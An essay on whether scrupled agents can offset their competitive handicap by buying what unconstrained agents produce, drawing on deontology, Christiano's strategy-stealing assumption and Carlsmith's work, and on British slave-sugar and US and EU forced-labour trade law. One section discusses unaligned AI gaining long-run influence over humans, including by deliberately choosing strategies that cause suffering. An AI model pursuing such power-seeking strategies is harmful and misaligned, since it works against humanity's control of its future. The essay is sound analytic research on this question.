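# Buying what one will not do: trade between scrupled and unconstrained agents, and the charge of complicity

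## Why scruples can cost influence, and the proposal to buy instead

Many people, firms and states refuse to do certain things even when they would gain by them, such as using forced labour, lying to customers or taking land that belongs to someone else. Moral philosophers call a rule against a kind of act a constraint if it holds even when breaking it would bring about more good, or fewer such acts by others. A scrupled agent, which may be a person, a firm, a state or an artificial agent, keeps such a constraint, while an unconstrained agent considers only what it stands to gain or lose. When the two compete for money, territory or power, the scrupled agent can fall behind if the forbidden act brings an advantage.

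A scrupled agent might be able to avoid this loss of influence through trade, by leaving the act to others and buying what it produces. This raises a partly economic question of whether the trade would work and a moral question of whether it would be honest. Both answers depend on what a constraint is.

### Constraints and whose acts they concern

The best-known modern account comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a state that only protects rights. Nozick treats rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the goal. He does not treat respect for rights as a goal to maximise. Someone who did would violate one right to prevent five violations elsewhere, and Nozick rejects that view, which he calls a utilitarianism of rights.

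Nozick's reason is the separateness of persons. People sometimes accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the person who suffers also benefits. When a society sacrifices one member for the others, there is no larger person who benefits overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* finds a gap in this argument. If harms and benefits cannot be summed across lives, it may follow that nobody has to sacrifice himself for others, but not yet that whoever imposes the sacrifice wrongs the victim. Nozick needs this further claim, and he bases it on the respect owed to a separate person.

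One can accept constraints without settling that dispute, and their structure matters more for the question of buying. McNaughton and Rawling illustrate it with a case in *Deontology*. Suppose I can stop you from killing two innocent people only by killing one innocent person myself. An absolute constraint against killing the innocent forbids me to do so, even though you would do wrong in killing the two and two deaths are worse than one. The constraint gives each of us the aim of not killing, rather than a common aim of minimizing killing. Philosophers call such a rule agent-relative because it refers back to the agent who has to follow it. Dougherty locates its mark in the emphasis one has to add when stating the rule, which is that the agent must make sure that she, *herself*, does not kill. On Portmore's definition, a moral view contains a restriction of this kind if it prohibits an act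 even to prevent two or more other people from each doing a comparable one.

Rawling, in a later book also called *Deontology*, describes threshold constraints, which forbid an act unless the case is tragic enough. An agent whose stakes reach the threshold could set the rule aside and would not need to buy anything. The proposal to buy therefore matters most to people who hold their constraints absolutely, and to others whose stakes fall short of the threshold.

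Consequentialists, who judge by results, can keep constraints too. McNaughton and Rawling discuss rule consequentialism, on which an act is wrong if the best general code of rules forbids it. Such a code would include a fairly simple rule against killing the innocent, and would not permit breaking that rule even to reduce the number of violations overall. The rule is agent-relative only because rules of that form do good. Someone who keeps a constraint for this reason would have to ask what a general practice of buying leads to, while someone who takes the constraint as basic can begin with the narrower question of whether buying is an instance of the forbidden act.

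### An argument that good aims cost nothing

The claim that scruples reduce influence is clearest as an exception to an argument for the opposite conclusion. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Jessica Taylor models a contest for power as a game in which *n* players each choose an action and the rules divide one unit of power among them. The division may also depend on some unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares and nothing else changes.

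Now let one coalition contain at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* above 1, and let the remaining players form its rival. Taylor proves that, given the rival's policy, the large coalition can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The proof is short:

1. The large coalition splits into *k* − 1 groups, each the size of the rival. Any players left over do as they like.
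2. Each group chooses its actions independently, from the same probability distribution that the rival uses.
3. By symmetry, each group expects the same share as the rival.
4. That makes *k* equal claimants, so the rival can expect at most 1/*k*, and the large coalition gets the rest.

If *k* = 100, a side with 99% of the players divides into 99 groups, each as effective as the rival with 1%, and expects to end with at least 99% of the power.

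The result guarantees a large coalition only its proportionate share, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of nearly two thirds cannot get more than half. Taylor also constructs games in which any majority can take almost everything, so small coalitions have no comparable guarantee. The proof assumes that the large coalition knows the rival's policy and can copy it. Taylor doubts that this is straightforward outside the model, where the best way to gain resources depends on one's position.

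Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies the argument to the long-run future. He imagines that unaligned AI, whose aims differ from people's, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People keep their 99% if, for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where it means using a strategy that the opponent could have used. In investment, for example, people can follow the same business plan as the AI, with the money going into a different bank account.

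Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to reason with, though not strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail.

### The exception for scruples

The eleventh way is that people care about things other than long-run influence. If the AI spends all its resources on influence and people spend a tenth of theirs on it, the AI competes with 1 unit against 9.9 and could end up with roughly 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that a majority might even recover, for instance by taxing savers.

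He is less sure about preferences over how one acquires resources. An agent "without such scruples", he writes, could pull ahead, and if the scruples are strong, this probably breaks the assumption. In the second step of Taylor's proof, each group copies the rival's distribution over actions, but a constraint rules out some of those actions. If the rival sometimes lies or steals, a group that never does so cannot copy it, and the appeal to symmetry fails. The scrupled side may still do well, because it may have other good strategies or because lying may not help, but the guarantee no longer holds. Unlike a decision to spend part of one's wealth on other things, the handicap can also recur every time the agent tries to acquire something.

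Christiano says strategy-stealing still works if the majority can agree to "crush anyone unscrupulous". He adds that a majority can often stop a minority outright without copying it. He also expects the problem to be small because he thinks most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, though he gives no estimate and says he is not confident about this.

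Wei Dai, commenting on the post, gave a reason to take the exception more seriously. An unaligned AI's most effective strategy might involve running many computer processes that suffer, and the AI might even choose such a strategy because scrupled competitors could not copy it. Christiano replied that he was not sure whether this was possible. If it is, the rival partly controls the size of the handicap.

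In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) supposes that people have learned to make AI pursue whatever aims they choose, and asks whether good values would still lose because of their content. He distinguishes this problem from an arms race, in which both sides waste resources and would prefer to stop, so an agreement could in principle help everyone. When strategy-stealing fails, meaning that one side cannot copy the other's strategy without giving up its own aims, the other side wins because of the difference in values and has much less reason to agree to anything. His extreme case is a locust-like agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and nobody who wanted the galaxy for some other purpose could copy that without losing what they were competing for.

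Carlsmith then lists further ways in which the assumption might fail, and deontological constraints come first: a rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when good agents are not. The others are these:

- The most competitive strategy may itself create suffering, exploitation or tyranny, or a risk of them.
- Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans, which gives their rivals a target.
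- Some agents do not mind if their successors come to hold different values, and save the cost of preventing it.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- Less reflective or less cautious agents may move faster, even when they are making mistakes by their own lights.

How much an agent's constraints handicap it depends on its competitors. Carlsmith conceded in answer to a question that a bad value system might contain constraints too, in which case the asymmetry between scrupled and unconstrained agents disappears.

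His first two entries overlap in practice, but they bear on buying in different ways. In *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview on the ForeCast podcast, Carlsmith gives the example that the most efficient political regime might depend on exploited workers. One agent may refuse to run such a regime because it must not exploit anyone. Another may refuse because it wants there to be less exploitation in the world. Buying the regime's products could help the first agent, at least on a narrow reading of its rule. It does not help the second, since the workers suffer just the same, and it may make things worse. The proposal to buy therefore addresses only constraints on what an agent itself does, not a dislike of the results.

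The interview also discusses the reply that an agent could compete ruthlessly now and live by its values later. This works for an agent that only wants to spend its wealth on gardens instead of factories, since it can build the factories first, but an agent whose values forbid the methods of competition can't put those values off in the same way.

Carlsmith's remedy resembles Christiano's. A civilisation could prevent the more competitive value systems from arising, or from growing strong enough to matter. This prospect frightens him because it requires a great deal of control from above and could end in tyranny or stagnation, but he thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of such control.

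### Keeping the rule and buying the product

Both remedies require power over the unconstrained agent, which a scrupled minority does not have, but buying requires only something to pay with. The scrupled agent keeps its constraint, lets others do what it will not do, and buys the result.

Neither Christiano nor Carlsmith considers this. Christiano mentions opportunities for trade, but only when discussing how powerful agents might bargain over the universe, and no one commenting on his post discusses buying as an answer to scruples. Carlsmith comes closest when replying to an audience member who suggests that markets reward people for meeting each other's wants. He says that markets respond to wants in proportion to the money behind them, so the outcome is only as good as the preferences of those who can pay. His reply is about markets in general, and neither it nor the rest of the talk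 or the interview settles whether a scrupled agent may use a market to make up its losses.

A scrupled agent can buy in two ways. In a spot purchase, it buys a product that already exists and that nobody made at its request. In a commission, it orders the product in advance, and the seller then does the forbidden act on its behalf. Three examples, one for each kind of forbidden act, show the difference.

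*Exploitation.* A clothing company refuses to use forced labour, but it makes a spot purchase of finished cloth from a mill that does use it. If the company orders next season's cloth from the same mill, it commissions the labour.

*Deception.* An investment firm will not lie to obtain information. A data broker has tricked people into handing over their financial records by posing as their bank, and is now selling the file. Buying the existing file would be a spot purchase. It would be a commission if the firm first told the broker whose records it wanted.

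In a case of appropriation, a state that will not seize land buys logs from a neighbour that has driven a community out of a forest and cut the timber. If the state instead signed a contract for timber from a forest the neighbour had yet to take, it would be commissioning the seizure.

In each pair the buyer can end up with the same goods at the same price, but the order of events differs. A spot purchase comes after the wrong, so this buyer's money cannot have caused it, whereas the request in a commission comes before the wrong and may cause it.

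Repeated buying makes it harder to distinguish buying finished goods from ordering them. If a company comes to the warehouse to buy cloth every spring, the mill will soon plan its output around the visit, even though the company never places an order. A public promise to buy any cloth at a fixed price names no seller and requests no particular bolt, but it could lead to as much forced labour as a contract would. Single purchases are easy to classify, but long commercial relationships are much harder, and an agent that hopes to keep up with a rival over decades will mostly have long relationships.

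Buying may not restore the scrupled agent's competitiveness, because the unconstrained agent it pays may be the rival it is trying to keep up with. In Taylor's game the shares of power always add up to one, so a trade between two sides cannot raise the share of both. A rival that cared only about its share would insist on a price that cancelled the buyer's gain. The proposal therefore needs sellers who also want something besides power, or sellers who compete with one another.

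It is unclear whether buying still counts as observing a constraint. The proposal depends on the constraint being agent-relative, so that the rule restricts only what *I* may do, and the mill, the broker and the neighbouring state are other agents. But Nozick held that people do not escape a constraint by acting through a state, because what they may not do to one another also limits what they may do through its apparatus. If that holds for a state that people set up, it may also hold for a supplier they pay.

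## Countries that banned a practice and kept buying its products

Britain freed the slaves in its colonies in the 1830s, and in 1846 it opened its market to sugar that slaves were still growing in Cuba and Brazil. The United States banned imports made with forced labour in 1930, but until 2016 it let them in whenever American producers could not supply enough of the same goods. Both countries forbade a practice at home but kept buying its products from abroad, roughly as the proposal recommends.

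Neither history is a clean test, because Britain and the United States did not start buying to keep up with a rival, and because a country is not a single agent, so some citizens can gain while others lose. But there is a good deal of evidence on what the sugar trade was worth to the buyer and some on how it affected slavery. The evidence on forced labour is thinner.

### Abstaining from slave-grown sugar and cotton

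Campaigners argued about buying long before governments legislated on it. In 1791 William Fox published an anonymous pamphlet, *An address to the people of Great Britain*, asking readers to give up West Indian sugar and rum. It was very cheap. Martha Gurney, a London bookseller, sold the eleventh edition for a penny and the twelfth, in the same year, for a halfpenny or 25 copies for a shilling. A Philadelphia printer brought out an American edition in 1792.

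The central claim of William Fox's 1791 pamphlet against West Indian sugar was that "if we purchase the commodity we participate in the crime". It held that the slave dealer, the slave holder and the slave driver were in effect agents the consumer hired to get him his sugar. On this view every customer hires them, even one who buys sugar already on the grocer's shelf.

The pamphlet also calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week, with rum in proportion, would prevent the slavery or murder of one person by abstaining for 21 months. That is about 455 pounds of sugar per person. If 38,000 such families abstained, by the same calculation, the slave trade to the British islands would end. These figures assume that planters grow a pound less for every pound a family refuses, and that they buy proportionally fewer slaves.

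This can be checked roughly against what happened. Thomas Clarkson, who toured Britain collecting evidence against the slave trade, estimated that about 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar. At five people to a family, that is 60,000 families, well above the target, yet British ships went on carrying slaves until Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Clarkson was a campaigner and had no way to count the abstainers, and many of their families probably used less than five pounds a week. A slave revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue also raised sugar prices from 1791, so some families may have given up sugar because they could no longer afford it. Even so, the arithmetic leaves out the Continent, where planters who lost customers in Britain could still sell.

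American opponents of slavery took up the idea in the nineteenth century as the free produce movement, whose members tried to buy only what free workers had made. Their first difficulty was finding such goods. In 1831 Lydia White, who kept a free-produce shop in Philadelphia, apologised to the abolitionist editor William Lloyd Garrison for her poor stock of cotton goods. Later that year she had so little of what he wanted that it was not worth sending. She thought that a factory for free-labour cotton might solve the supply problem and persuade some southern growers to switch to free labour. Samuel Philbrick, an abolitionist in Massachusetts, complained that nobody could get free-labour cotton in Boston. He suggested that more people would give up slave-grown goods if they had a steady supply of free-labour goods at a competitive price.

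Planters in the American South seem to have obtained slave labour for substantially less than free labour would have cost them, even as the price of slaves rose dramatically. Free-produce shops, which sold goods made without slave labour, therefore paid more for their cotton. They also had to recover the cost of finding and vouching for the goods from a small number of customers, who could buy for less at other shops nearby.

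Garrison supported the boycott at first but gave it up in the 1830s. He came to think that slave produce was so mixed into the world's commerce and credit that nobody could avoid it, and that trying to do so drew effort away from abolition. Another abolitionist compared using free produce as a principal weapon against slavery to "bailing out the Atlantic with a spoon". The movement survived, and from the mid-1840s black abolitionists joined the Quakers in it. Henry Highland Garnet and others carried the campaign to Britain, where it turned increasingly to finding cotton grown by free workers.

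Sarah Pugh, an abolitionist who kept up the boycott, partly accepted the objection. She believed that slavery would end if all consumers withdrew their support, but she told her niece that she could never know whether her own abstention had helped any slave. She abstained anyway because, in her words, "I had to live with my own conscience". Her constraint covered purchases as well as acts, so an agent who shares it cannot use trade to make up for what it gives up by not doing the acts itself, however favourable the price.

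### Sugar after emancipation

The British government could do more than abstain, because it could tax foreign sugar. Emancipation came in 1834, and the "apprenticeship" that still tied freed people to the plantations ended in 1838. Absell (2025), in *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*, calculates that between 1834 and 1846 the duty on foreign sugar averaged 288 percent of its price, against 72 percent for West Indian sugar. As a result, hardly anyone in Britain bought foreign sugar, most of which was slave-grown.

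British merchants still imported sugar from Cuba, Brazil, Java and the Philippines throughout these years and re-exported all of it, mainly to Belgium, Holland, Italy and Prussia. Britain had stopped using slaves and eating most foreign slave-grown sugar, but it continued to earn money by handling that sugar.

Protecting colonial sugar became expensive once the colonies produced less. Between 1838 and 1850, West Indian supply shrank by 26 percent on average. India and Mauritius made up some of the difference, but the price in Britain still rose to a 20-year high. According to The National Archives' *The Great Experiment*, sugar had been a necessity for working people and was fast becoming a luxury.

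Robert Peel's government tried a compromise, lowering the duty on foreign sugar from countries without slavery while keeping a prohibitive duty on slave-grown sugar. The rates below, in shillings per hundredweight (112 pounds) of raw muscovado sugar, come from Absell.

| From | Colonial | Foreign, slave-grown | Foreign, free-labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1840 | 25 | 66 | 66 |
| November 1844 | 25 | 66 | 36 |
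| March 1845 | 14 | 63 | 23 |
| August 1846 | 14 | 21 | 21 |

The compromise resembled the free produce movement on a national scale, and it too suffered from short supply. Much less free-labour sugar arrived than Peel had hoped, but he still proposed in 1846 to keep excluding slave-grown sugar. His government then fell, and within three weeks of taking office Lord John Russell announced that he would end the distinction between the two kinds and gradually equalise the duties. The Sugar Duties Act of 1846 cut the rate on slave-grown sugar by two thirds in a single month, and the last of the colonial preference ended in 1854.

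### What Britain gained and who paid

To measure the gain, Absell collected monthly prices in London and import volumes at Liverpool for ten sugar-producing countries from 1840 to 1853. He first estimated how much of each duty cut reached British buyers. The share was 93 percent for Cuba and 88 percent for Brazil, because sellers there raised their prices only slightly when the duty fell. It was between 13 and 21 percent for West Indian colonies other than Barbados. These estimates are upper bounds, because he assumed that importers added no markup.

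He then multiplies each group's share of sugar spending by the share of the cut that buyers received and by the size of the cut, which he measures in logarithms, so that it can exceed 1:

- Foreign sugar: 0.24 × 0.91 × 1.58 ≈ 0.34
- Colonial sugar: 0.76 × 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.09

The two add up to a consumption gain of 43 percent of the level before the Act, or 31 percent counting only the sugar that stayed in Britain. He attributes 57 percent of the consumption gain to Cuba and Brazil. He also estimates that deadweight loss, the value lost when a duty prevents sales that buyer and seller both want, fell by an amount equal to between 29 and 41 percent of the value of sugar imports. Nearly all of that reduction came from trade with the two slave economies.

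I trust the direction of these figures more than their size, which depends on estimated responses to price. But the little evidence on shop prices is consistent with them. The Grey Coat Hospital, a London charity school, paid 8.5 pence a pound for sugar in 1840 and 4.5 pence in 1848.

For Britain and its colonies together, the gain almost disappeared. In his preferred estimate, real income fell by 0.15 percentage points. Trade with foreign suppliers added 0.15 points and trade with the East Indies added 0.04, but trade with the West Indies subtracted 0.34. His other estimates are mostly close to zero. Customs revenue also fell, although the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Charles Wood, had forecast a rise of 27 percent.

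Lord George Bentinck, who led the opposition to the Act, had predicted a loss of this kind. "Somebody must lose", he told the Commons, and the money would go either to the planters of Brazil and Cuba or to British ones. Some of the loss fell on recently freed slaves. Earl Grey, the colonial secretary, expected labourers to bear most of the loss from lower sugar prices, and in Antigua the daily wage for field work dropped from 1 shilling 10 pence to 6 pence. In Guiana, Grenada and Tobago workers seem to have resisted such cuts, and the planters had to absorb more of the loss. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, lists petitions from planters and merchants in July 1846 asking for help with "the Obtaining of Labour".

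Trade helps a buyer only if the price is below what the goods would cost to produce without the forbidden act, and foreign sugar easily met that condition. Competition among Cuban, Brazilian and Philippine sellers kept the price far below what the sugar was worth to British buyers. Households gained, but the producers who had given up slavery, as Parliament required, lost customers to producers who had not. This kind of purchase therefore hurts an agent that wants to stay competitive as a producer.

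Cotton is a better example of buying that added to a country's strength. British mills ran largely on cotton grown by American slaves, both before and after Britain freed its own slaves, and Parliament never imposed a barrier against it like the one against sugar. Because cotton was a raw material, cheap supplies helped an export industry as well as consumers. How much the low cost of slave labour contributed to that industry's growth is still disputed.

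### Whether the purchases strengthened slavery

Absell concludes that Bentinck was right and that the Act stimulated the production of slave-grown sugar. But he has no direct measure of the Act's effect on production in Cuba or Brazil, and relies on several pieces of indirect evidence.

The best of these comes from Pernambuco, in north-eastern Brazil. The British consul there reported that sugar exports rose from 40,000 to 61,000 tons after the Act, while the average price rose by about a quarter. He attributed the increase partly to an abundant harvest. But a good harvest would normally lower the price, so the higher price suggests that demand had also grown.

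Slave arrivals in Bahia and Pernambuco were also higher, by 994 a year, in 1846–1851 than in 1840–1845. The paper gives a total difference of 12,780 people, but 994 a year over six years is only about 6,000. Comparing two periods cannot separate the effect of the Act from that of other changes in Brazil. It may also understate an early surge, because the later period includes 1850 and 1851, when Brazil closed its slave trade under pressure from the Royal Navy. Britain was spending money to stop slave ships while its shoppers bought goods from the planters those ships supplied.

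Cuba does not offer a clean comparison because a hurricane in 1846 disrupted both sugar exports and slave arrivals. Both recovered in the 1850s. Absell thinks it reasonable to attribute much of that growth to the British market, but the timing alone cannot establish this.

Historians also disagree about how far the Act damaged the West Indies. Supply had begun to contract in 1838, eight years before the Act, when freed people could leave the plantations. Where land was scarce, as in Barbados, they had fewer alternatives and planters could cut wages more easily. The Act made things worse for many estates, but output would have fallen anyway after emancipation because too few people were willing to work on them. Another dispute is whether free traders such as Richard Cobden sincerely opposed slavery or found it convenient to say so.

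### How Parliament defended the trade

Few supporters of the Act defended slavery. Some admitted that it would encourage the slave trade, but called this a necessary evil outweighed by cheaper sugar for the working class and higher revenue. A consequentialist could accept that argument if the benefits were in fact greater than the harm, but someone who thinks buying slave-grown sugar is wrong in itself could not.

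Other supporters argued from replaceability, saying that refusing slave-grown sugar would not prevent the wrong because consumers on the Continent would buy the sugar instead. They were partly right, since British merchants had been sending it there for years, and some of what Britons ate after 1846 would otherwise have gone to Prussia or Holland. But if the Continent would have bought all of it on the same terms, opening the British market would not have raised the price that foreign planters received. Absell finds that the price did rise slightly, with sellers keeping about a tenth of the duty cut.

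Peel and a few others were more hopeful. They expected free labour to outcompete slave labour in an open market and so show other countries that slavery was inefficient. Evelyn Denison told the Commons that the best weapon against the slave trade was to grow sugar successfully with free workers. If he had been right, buying from slave-owners would have helped put them out of business. But Brazil and the Spanish West Indies kept taking market share from the British colonies until the 1870s, after which subsidised European beet sugar drove out both free and slave producers.

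Bentinck answered that the country had already paid £20 million to compensate slave-owners and another £24 million in higher sugar prices to discourage slavery elsewhere. He claimed that almost every man in England would cheerfully pay an extra penny per pound of sugar to continue. The Commons passed the Act by 265 votes to 135. Bentinck's appeal to conscience also served an obvious interest, since the duties he defended protected British planters. The American law on forced labour reflects the same mixture of motives.

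### The American ban and its exception

Section 307 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 prohibits the import of goods made wholly or in part by forced labour. For most of its history it contained an exception. According to CBP, the US customs agency, importers could bring in certain forced-labour goods if American output was too small to meet the "consumptive demands of the United States".

The exception depended on what American industry could produce, regardless of how badly the workers were treated. Suppose that forced labourers abroad produced both cotton and cocoa. American farmers grow plenty of cotton, so the ban would apply to it. Cocoa barely grows in the United States, so an importer could invoke the exception. The law thus kept out goods that competed with American products and admitted goods that Americans could not easily make, much as a law meant only to protect American industry would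 have done.

Buying is also most useful to a scrupled agent in these cases, because it gains most from goods it cannot produce itself. Buyers justified their purchases by need, and that justification grew stronger as they became more dependent on the supplier.

Congress removed the exception in a law signed on 24 February 2016. The ban has since applied to purchases regardless of domestic supply, so the American rule covers buying as well as making. The same law requires the customs agency to report to Congress every year on how many shipments it has refused (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

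According to *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for importers, US officials who reasonably suspect forced labour issue a withhold release order and detain the goods at the port. The importer then has three months to export the goods, destroy them or show that they are admissible. If officials have probable cause, a stricter test, they can issue a formal finding and seize the goods. The orders can reach well beyond the best-known cases. Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) lists three from June 2026, on copper from a producer in Serbia and garments from two factories in Jordan.

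### The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act

Congress went further for goods from Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where the US government says that the state holds Uyghurs and other minorities and forces them to work. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, presumes that anything made there, even in part, involves forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* warns that officials may also detain goods from other countries if any of the materials came from Xinjiang.

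The published figures on enforcement do not fit together well:

- Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) counts more than 18,000 shipments, worth about $3.81 billion, that officials had reviewed between 2022 and early 2026. About 7,325 of them fell in the fiscal year 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before.
- McAllister and colleagues count 17,651 detentions and 10,959 refusals between the start of fiscal year 2025 and April 2026, worth only $294.76 million.
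- Miller (2026), in *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard*, reports $69.16 million of suspect goods in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026.

If both counts measured the same thing, there would have been more than 10,000 detentions in the seven months to April 2026, over twice the monthly rate of the previous year. But McAllister and colleagues say that enforcement was generally in line with the previous year, so the two counts may use different units. The trend is also unclear, since The Capitol Forum's *Trump’s U.S. Customs Border Patrol Reduced Policing Forced Labor Violations* found 40 percent fewer stopped shipments between March and July than in the same months a year earlier.

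By any of these counts, officials stop a very small part of American imports, which exceed $3 trillion a year. The law may work mainly by deterring importers before they order anything, which detention figures cannot measure. In the count by McAllister and colleagues, electronics made up about three fifths of the value of detained goods, and clothing, footwear and textiles only about 3 percent. This could be because clothing firms have found other cotton, or because officials find cotton hard to trace once it has become cloth.

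### Where the refused goods go

A ban on buying goods made with forced labour reduces that labour only if the goods do not go to someone else instead. American procedure leaves room for this, because an importer may export a shipment that officials exclude. A manufacturer that uses cotton picked both with and without forced labour can also send the cloth made without it to the United States and the rest elsewhere, while forced labourers pick as much cotton as before.

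Economic theory suggests that importers who must avoid Xinjiang will compete for other supplies and push their price up, while the refused goods will become cheaper and more attractive to buyers in the markets that still accept them. The size of these effects for Xinjiang goods is uncertain, and the detention figures cannot be used to estimate it because they do not include prices or destinations. Diversion is easier to see in the sugar trade. High duties kept foreign sugar from British households, and it went to the Continent instead, much of it through British ports.

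The US government believes that diversion matters. In June 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative found that 54 economies had failed to impose and enforce a ban on forced-labour imports and that six more had failed to enforce the bans they had. According to Morgan Lewis, the Office reasoned that these failures help goods get around existing bans and put companies that do not use forced labour at a disadvantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation* gives the economic argument that forced labour lowers a firm's costs and so lets it undercut American exporters in third countries. The exporters' disadvantage is an example of the scrupled agent's handicap. However, the government was arguing for a measure it wanted to take, and its argument does not show how many goods were diverted.

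On 24 July 2026 tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent took effect on all 60 economies. USTR (2026) presents them as a response to the failure of decades of moral persuasion to remove forced labour from supply chains. National Law Review's *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs on Imports* explains that economies that had adopted or promised an import ban generally received the lower rate. The United States was now trying to make other buyers refuse goods made with forced labour, as well as trying to avoid them itself. This is closer to Christiano's and Carlsmith's remedies than to trade with the unscrupulous.

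The tariffs are a blunt way of doing this. According to National Law Review's *Administration Imposes Broad Forced-Labor Section 301 Tariffs as Section 122 Surcharge Expires*, a firm with a clean supply chain pays the same duty as any other, and paying it does not make forced-labour goods legal. The motive is also open to doubt. The tariffs began just as a temporary 10 percent surcharge expired, and de Guzman (2026) reports in *Trump’s New Tariffs on Over 80 Countries, Explained* that the administration had been looking for replacements since the Supreme Court struck down most of its earlier tariffs. Mondaq's *From IEEPA To Section 301* (2026) lists an exemption for goods that the United States cannot produce in sufficient quantity or find elsewhere. This exemption resembles the old consumptive demand clause, but it lifts only the tariff, not the import ban.

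### The European regulation

The European Union has adopted its own ban on products made with forced labour, Regulation 2024/3015, which will apply from 14 December 2027. According to Mondaq's *EU Forced Labor Guidelines*, it covers every kind of product and every company, of any size, that sells in the EU or exports from it. A product is banned if forced labour was used at any stage of its production, however small the component involved.

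The regulation's ban includes exports, and authorities can order a company to withdraw the goods and dispose of them. A European company therefore cannot respond to a ban by selling the same stock abroad, as an American importer may, though producers outside Europe can still send their goods to other markets. Mondaq's *欧盟《〈禁止强迫劳动产品条例〉实施指南》发布*, a guide for Chinese companies, points out that goods made or imported before December 2027 may also fall under the ban if a company puts them on the market afterwards. It makes no difference whether the forced labour ended before the law applied, so a spot purchase gets no special treatment.

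The EU ban places a lighter burden of proof on companies than the American law on Xinjiang does. European authorities have to show that a product breaks the ban, and they cannot presume that it does because of the region it comes from. But they can use indirect evidence. National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes its Guidelines on the EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026) notes that where a state imposes the labour, credible reports from courts, UN bodies or academic researchers may be enough without proof about the particular product.

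The European Commission was due to give companies guidelines and a database of forced-labour risks by 14 June 2026, but it published the guidelines late that month and was still developing the database in July. Mondaq's *EU Forced Labor Regulation* asks whether the EU should postpone the ban because of these delays. Until the ban applies, there is no European evidence on prices or diversion.

A ban can also end a sale without helping the people who made the goods. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), published with civil society organisations and trade unions, calls on companies that receive complaints of forced labour to ensure that affected workers have access to full and effective remedies. If a company only drops the supplier, the workers are still owed for what they have already made.

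## What a constraint covers: doing, ordering, assisting and using

Whether a purchase breaks a constraint depends on which rule the buyer is trying to keep, and people who agree that an act is wrong can hold different rules about it. Neither Sarah Pugh nor the ministers who let Cuban sugar into Britain kept slaves. Pugh gave up slave-grown goods because she thought her rule against slavery also covered what she bought, while the ministers acted as though their rule did not extend to purchases.

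### One purchase under five rules

Suppose that an estate has been cutting down trees in a wood that belongs to a neighbouring village, without the village's permission. A boatbuilder who would never do this himself needs planks. He could buy some that are already in the estate's yard, which the estate cut with no particular buyer in mind. Or he could sign a contract in spring for a hundred planks in autumn, knowing that the estate will have to cut them in the village's wood. Call the cutting of other people's trees X. The boatbuilder's constraint might then be any of these rules:

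- *Do not do X.* Both purchases comply, because the estate does the cutting.
- *Do not order X.* He may buy the planks in the yard, but the autumn contract breaks the rule.
- *Do not assist X.* The contract breaks this rule too, since an assured sale makes it easier for the estate to hire woodcutters. The planks in the yard are a harder case. His money cannot help with cutting that is already over, but it may pay for more.
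- *Do not use the products of X.* Both purchases break the rule, and they would do so even if the estate had closed down and would never cut another tree.
- *Minimise X.* Either purchase might comply or not, depending on how many trees the estate cuts as a result.

The first four rules are each stricter on buyers than the last, but minimising does not fit on that scale. Suppose the estate plans to take 300 trees, and the boatbuilder offers a good price for the timber from 100 of them if the estate leaves the other 200 standing. A rule against ordering X forbids this bargain, but someone who wants to minimise X should make it unless he can find a better one.

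Stolen timber also differs from cloth made by forced labour because the village may still own the planks. If it does, a boatbuilder who carts them home is taking what belongs to others, and he may break even a narrow rule against appropriation. He could avoid this by defining X as the cutting alone, but a rule that forbade him to cut down the village's trees and let him keep them once somebody else had cut them would be odd. With appropriation, then, acquiring the product can repeat the original wrong in a way that it does not with exploitation or deception.

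### Keeping a rule while the wrongs increase

The rule against doing X can permit a purchase that the rule to minimise X forbids. Suppose the money for the planks in the yard would let the estate buy another team of oxen and take fifty more of the village's trees. A boatbuilder who need only avoid cutting trees himself may still buy the planks, but one who must minimise the cutting may not. Conversely, if a boatbuilder could prevent those fifty thefts by felling one of the village's trees across the estate's cart track, the rule to minimise X would require him to fell it, and the rule against doing X would forbid it.

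The cart track is an example of the paradox of deontology, which Samuel Scheffler set out in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). If cutting down the village's trees is so objectionable that the boatbuilder must never do it, then presumably one such act is less bad than fifty. It then seems irrational to forbid him the one act that would prevent the fifty. Scheffler looked for a rationale for such rules and found none that satisfied him.

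Some defenders of constraints answer that each person is specially responsible for his own acts, not for managing everyone else's. Others start from the victims. They argue that the villagers have a claim that nobody take their trees, and that this claim would be weaker if it gave way whenever one theft would prevent a larger number.

Either answer would explain why the boatbuilder may leave the cart track alone, but neither does as much to justify the purchase. In the paradox, other people do more wrong because an agent refuses to do something wrong, whereas here they do more wrong because a buyer acts for his own advantage. Someone could consistently hold that the villagers' claim forbids him to fell one tree to save fifty and also forbids him to pay for the felling of the fifty. So the fact that constraints are agent-relative shows that a buyer can keep the narrow rule, but not that it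 is the right rule.

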